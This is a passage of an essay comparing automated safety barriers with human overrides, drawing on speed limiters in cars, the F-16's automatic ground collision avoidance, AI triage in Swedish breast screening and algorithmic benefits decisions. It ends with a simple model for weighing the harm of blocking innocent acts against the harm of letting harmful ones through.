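Trials suggest that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reduces speeding. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* mentions a Swedish study of several thousand drivers over more than a year, in which every type of ISA reduced speeding violations. When New York City (2024) tested ISA in 270 of its fleet vehicles, the time spent driving more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, and the effect on habitual speeders was similar. Unlike private owners, though, fleet drivers have an employer who can insist that they leave the device on. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, forecasts that ISA will cut collisions by 30% and deaths by 20%, according to the British motoring company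 RAC.

The effect of ISA depends largely on how many drivers switch it off. In a German survey of more than 500 lorry drivers, 16% said they did, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Car drivers may well differ. Before the EU adopted the rules, a carmakers' survey found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that used sound, according to ETSC's *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*. Carmakers have had to report how much of the time drivers leave ISA on, and the Commission was due to receive the first totals in July 2024. Those figures would settle how much drivers use ISA, but they don't seem to be public.

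The effect of ISA also depends on which drivers switch it off. Suppose it cuts speeding by 64% among drivers who leave it on, and 16% of drivers switch it off. Total speeding falls by about 54% if those who switch it off speed no more than anyone else, but by only 32% if they did half of all speeding before ISA.

Some drivers have a good reason to switch off intelligent speed assist, because it gets the limit wrong. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports on tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre. The worst car displayed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's 90% standard, but it was right at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. On a ten-mile trip with 20 changes of limit, for example, a car that showed the wrong limit for 300 yards after five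 of them would be right for more than 91% of the distance but wrong at a quarter of the changes, which are what the driver notices. Even the best car was wrong at about one change in ten, and all three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph or 100 mph. Errors like these make the override a safety feature, since a car that dropped to 5 mph on a motorway and stayed there could kill somebody.

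### Taking over at the last moment

Since late 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a very different kind of barrier, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to pull up. If she does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and hands back control.

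In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from the ground when it levelled itself.

The designers gave the collision-avoidance system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would make their job impossible. The system therefore acts only when almost no pilot would still choose to stay on the current path, and a pilot who disagrees can override it.

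Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining years of service. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so it isn't a neutral source, and a count of rescues is not a controlled comparison. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly crash without intervention.

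An unconscious pilot gives up very little agency, because she can't exercise any at the time and will regain all of it if the system saves her. A conscious pilot who has lost track of which way is up is a harder case. This happened to an F-22 pilot over Alaska in June 2020, and the system saved the aircraft. The override lets a pilot correct the system's mistakes, but a disoriented pilot could also use it to cancel a manoeuvre she needs because she wrongly believes she is climbing.

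This design works only where a machine can recognise the last moment before harm and still has time to act. A benefits office has no such moment that a sensor could detect. Automatic emergency braking works in a similar way on the road, and only 5% of the German lorry drivers said they switched it off, compared with 56% for the system that keeps a lorry in its lane. Drivers seem to tolerate a machine that rarely intervenes. But emergency braking can't replace a speed limit, because a child may run out too close to a fast car for it to stop in time.

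### The machine sorts, people decide

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so the MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. The software gave each scan a risk score, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious spots to help the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

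*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results and also reported interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due.

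| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the software group, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but stronger than the statistics allow.

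Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the extra cancers it found were probably small tumours that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous tumour two years early can matter a great deal, but these results don't include deaths, so we can't tell from them how many lives the software saves.

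This arrangement works well partly because the software can't deny anyone a reading by a radiologist. If it wrongly gives a scan a low score, the woman loses a second reader, but one radiologist still examines her scan and decides whether to call her back. So radiologists keep the final say, but the software determines how much of their attention each woman gets. However, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists. If later systems do better still, the case for keeping a human reader will have to rest more on accountability to the patient than on skill at finding tumours.

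### Choosing the barrier in advance

Green would move human control earlier, to before a government agency starts using an algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

The agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses are off limits however accurate the software is, and for Green these include facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown that the algorithm can be trusted:

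| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests running experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring the system once it is in use. The monitoring should also check whether officials are losing their sense of responsibility.

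In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green uses a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the model for local government. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, and the city council discusses it in public before voting.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system and makes it harder for them to blame a junior official later. It might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to defend its legally doubtful income averaging in public. But officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and an agency could also be dishonest in a report it writes about itself. Green asks agencies to prove that human oversight works but gives no comparable evidence that public review does, and he concedes that getting the public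 to participate is still difficult.

### Does a vote protect the person at the barrier?

Suppose a town votes for speed limiters, and a year later a resident's car refuses to go above 30 mph. If she voted for them, her agency is arguably intact, because she helped to make the decision. She might have wanted to slow everybody else down and accepted the same limit on herself in return. A March 2025 survey by the British road safety charity Brake suggests that many people think this way. Two-thirds of drivers wanted speed assistance, emergency braking and drowsiness detection to be mandatory in new vehicles, although 35% had switched off at least one safety feature themselves. These could be almost entirely different people, so the results don't prove hypocrisy. But somebody could consistently want a rule for everyone and still dislike it on a particular morning.

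Her neighbour who voted against the limiters had a say and can campaign to repeal them, as American drivers did with the seat-belt interlock, but the decision was not his. Someone who moved to the town last month had no say at all. A vote makes a barrier more legitimate, especially when the voters are also the people who will face it, but it doesn't make the barrier each person's own choice. Most adults in the town drive and nearly all of them cross the road, whereas most of the voters who approve a strict benefits system will never apply to it.

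Appeals and explanations matter more in a benefits office than in a car. An appeal can't help a driver in an emergency, so any exception for her has to be available in the car. A benefits applicant who learns which fact led to her refusal can show that it is wrong, and an appeal lets her make arguments that the automated system couldn't consider. But a successful appeal can't undo every harm. If the agency stops her rent money in March and apologises in September, she may have lost her flat in between. Continuing the payments until somebody has heard the appeal would protect her much better, though some of the money would go to people who turn out not to qualify.

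### When is an override worth having?

The choice between a firm barrier and one that people can override comes down to a comparison of harms. Let *p* be the share of blocked acts that really would be harmful, *H* the average harm if one of these goes ahead, and *B* the average harm of blocking an innocent one. With an override, people push through with a share *r* of the innocent acts and a share *s* of the harmful ones. The override prevents more harm than it causes if

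*r*(1 − *p*)*B* > *spH*.

Suppose a speed limiter blocks 1,000 attempts to speed, ten of them in real emergencies, and that blocking a driver in an emergency is 50 times as bad as letting an ordinary driver speed. If all ten drivers in emergencies use an override, it prevents as much harm as 500 ordinary cases of speeding would cause. The override is then worth having as long as fewer than 500 of the other 990 drivers use it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If people's choices have value apart from their results, that is another reason to have the override.

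Four things about a case affect the answer:

- **How grave the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it.** A death raises *H*, and favours a firm barrier. An eviction caused by a mistaken refusal raises *B*.
- **How clearly a rule can define the harm.** The vaguer the definition, the more innocent acts a machine will block.
- **How often exceptions arise.** Frequent exceptions also lower *p*, even if the machine applies the rule perfectly.
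- **Who bears the harm.** A pilot who wrongly cancels a recovery dies, so she has every reason not to. A driver who wrongly overrides a limiter puts other people at risk as well, so *s* will probably be higher.

A speed limiter and a benefits decision come out very differently:

| | Speed limiter | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if a bad case gets through | Possibly a death, though rarely on any one trip | Money, spread over all taxpayers |
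| Harm if a good case is blocked | Usually a few minutes | Possibly hunger or eviction |
| Definition | A number on a sign, which cars sometimes misread | Clear for age, vague for "good reason" |
| Exceptions | Rare | Common |
| Who suffers from a wrongful block | The driver, and occasionally a passenger | The applicant and her family |

For ordinary drivers, a speed limiter they can override seems right, at least while cars misread as many signs as Thatcham found. Some people will die because a driver overrode it. A driver convicted of racing has already shown how she would use an override, so a court has good grounds to give her a limiter she can't override for a while. In an emergency, she can call an ambulance, as people without cars do.

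The benefits office should give its software more freedom to approve claims than to refuse them. The software could approve claims that clearly meet the rules and send every possible refusal to an official who has the file and enough time to read it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that staff must be able to verify that the software is working correctly, and that responsibility must be clearly traceable to a human. They also see value in having many officials with different moral outlooks, because colleagues correct one another and somebody may refuse to carry out a bad instruction. Identical software in every office would remove that protection. However, relying on many officials means that two applicants with the same problem may get different answers, so the agency would still need common rules and a way to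 compare its officials' decisions.

This design would cost more in staff and let through some claims that a stricter system would stop. The agency could later try to recover what it paid on those claims, but a person would have to check each repayment demand too, because demanding money someone doesn't owe can do as much damage as wrongly refusing a claim.
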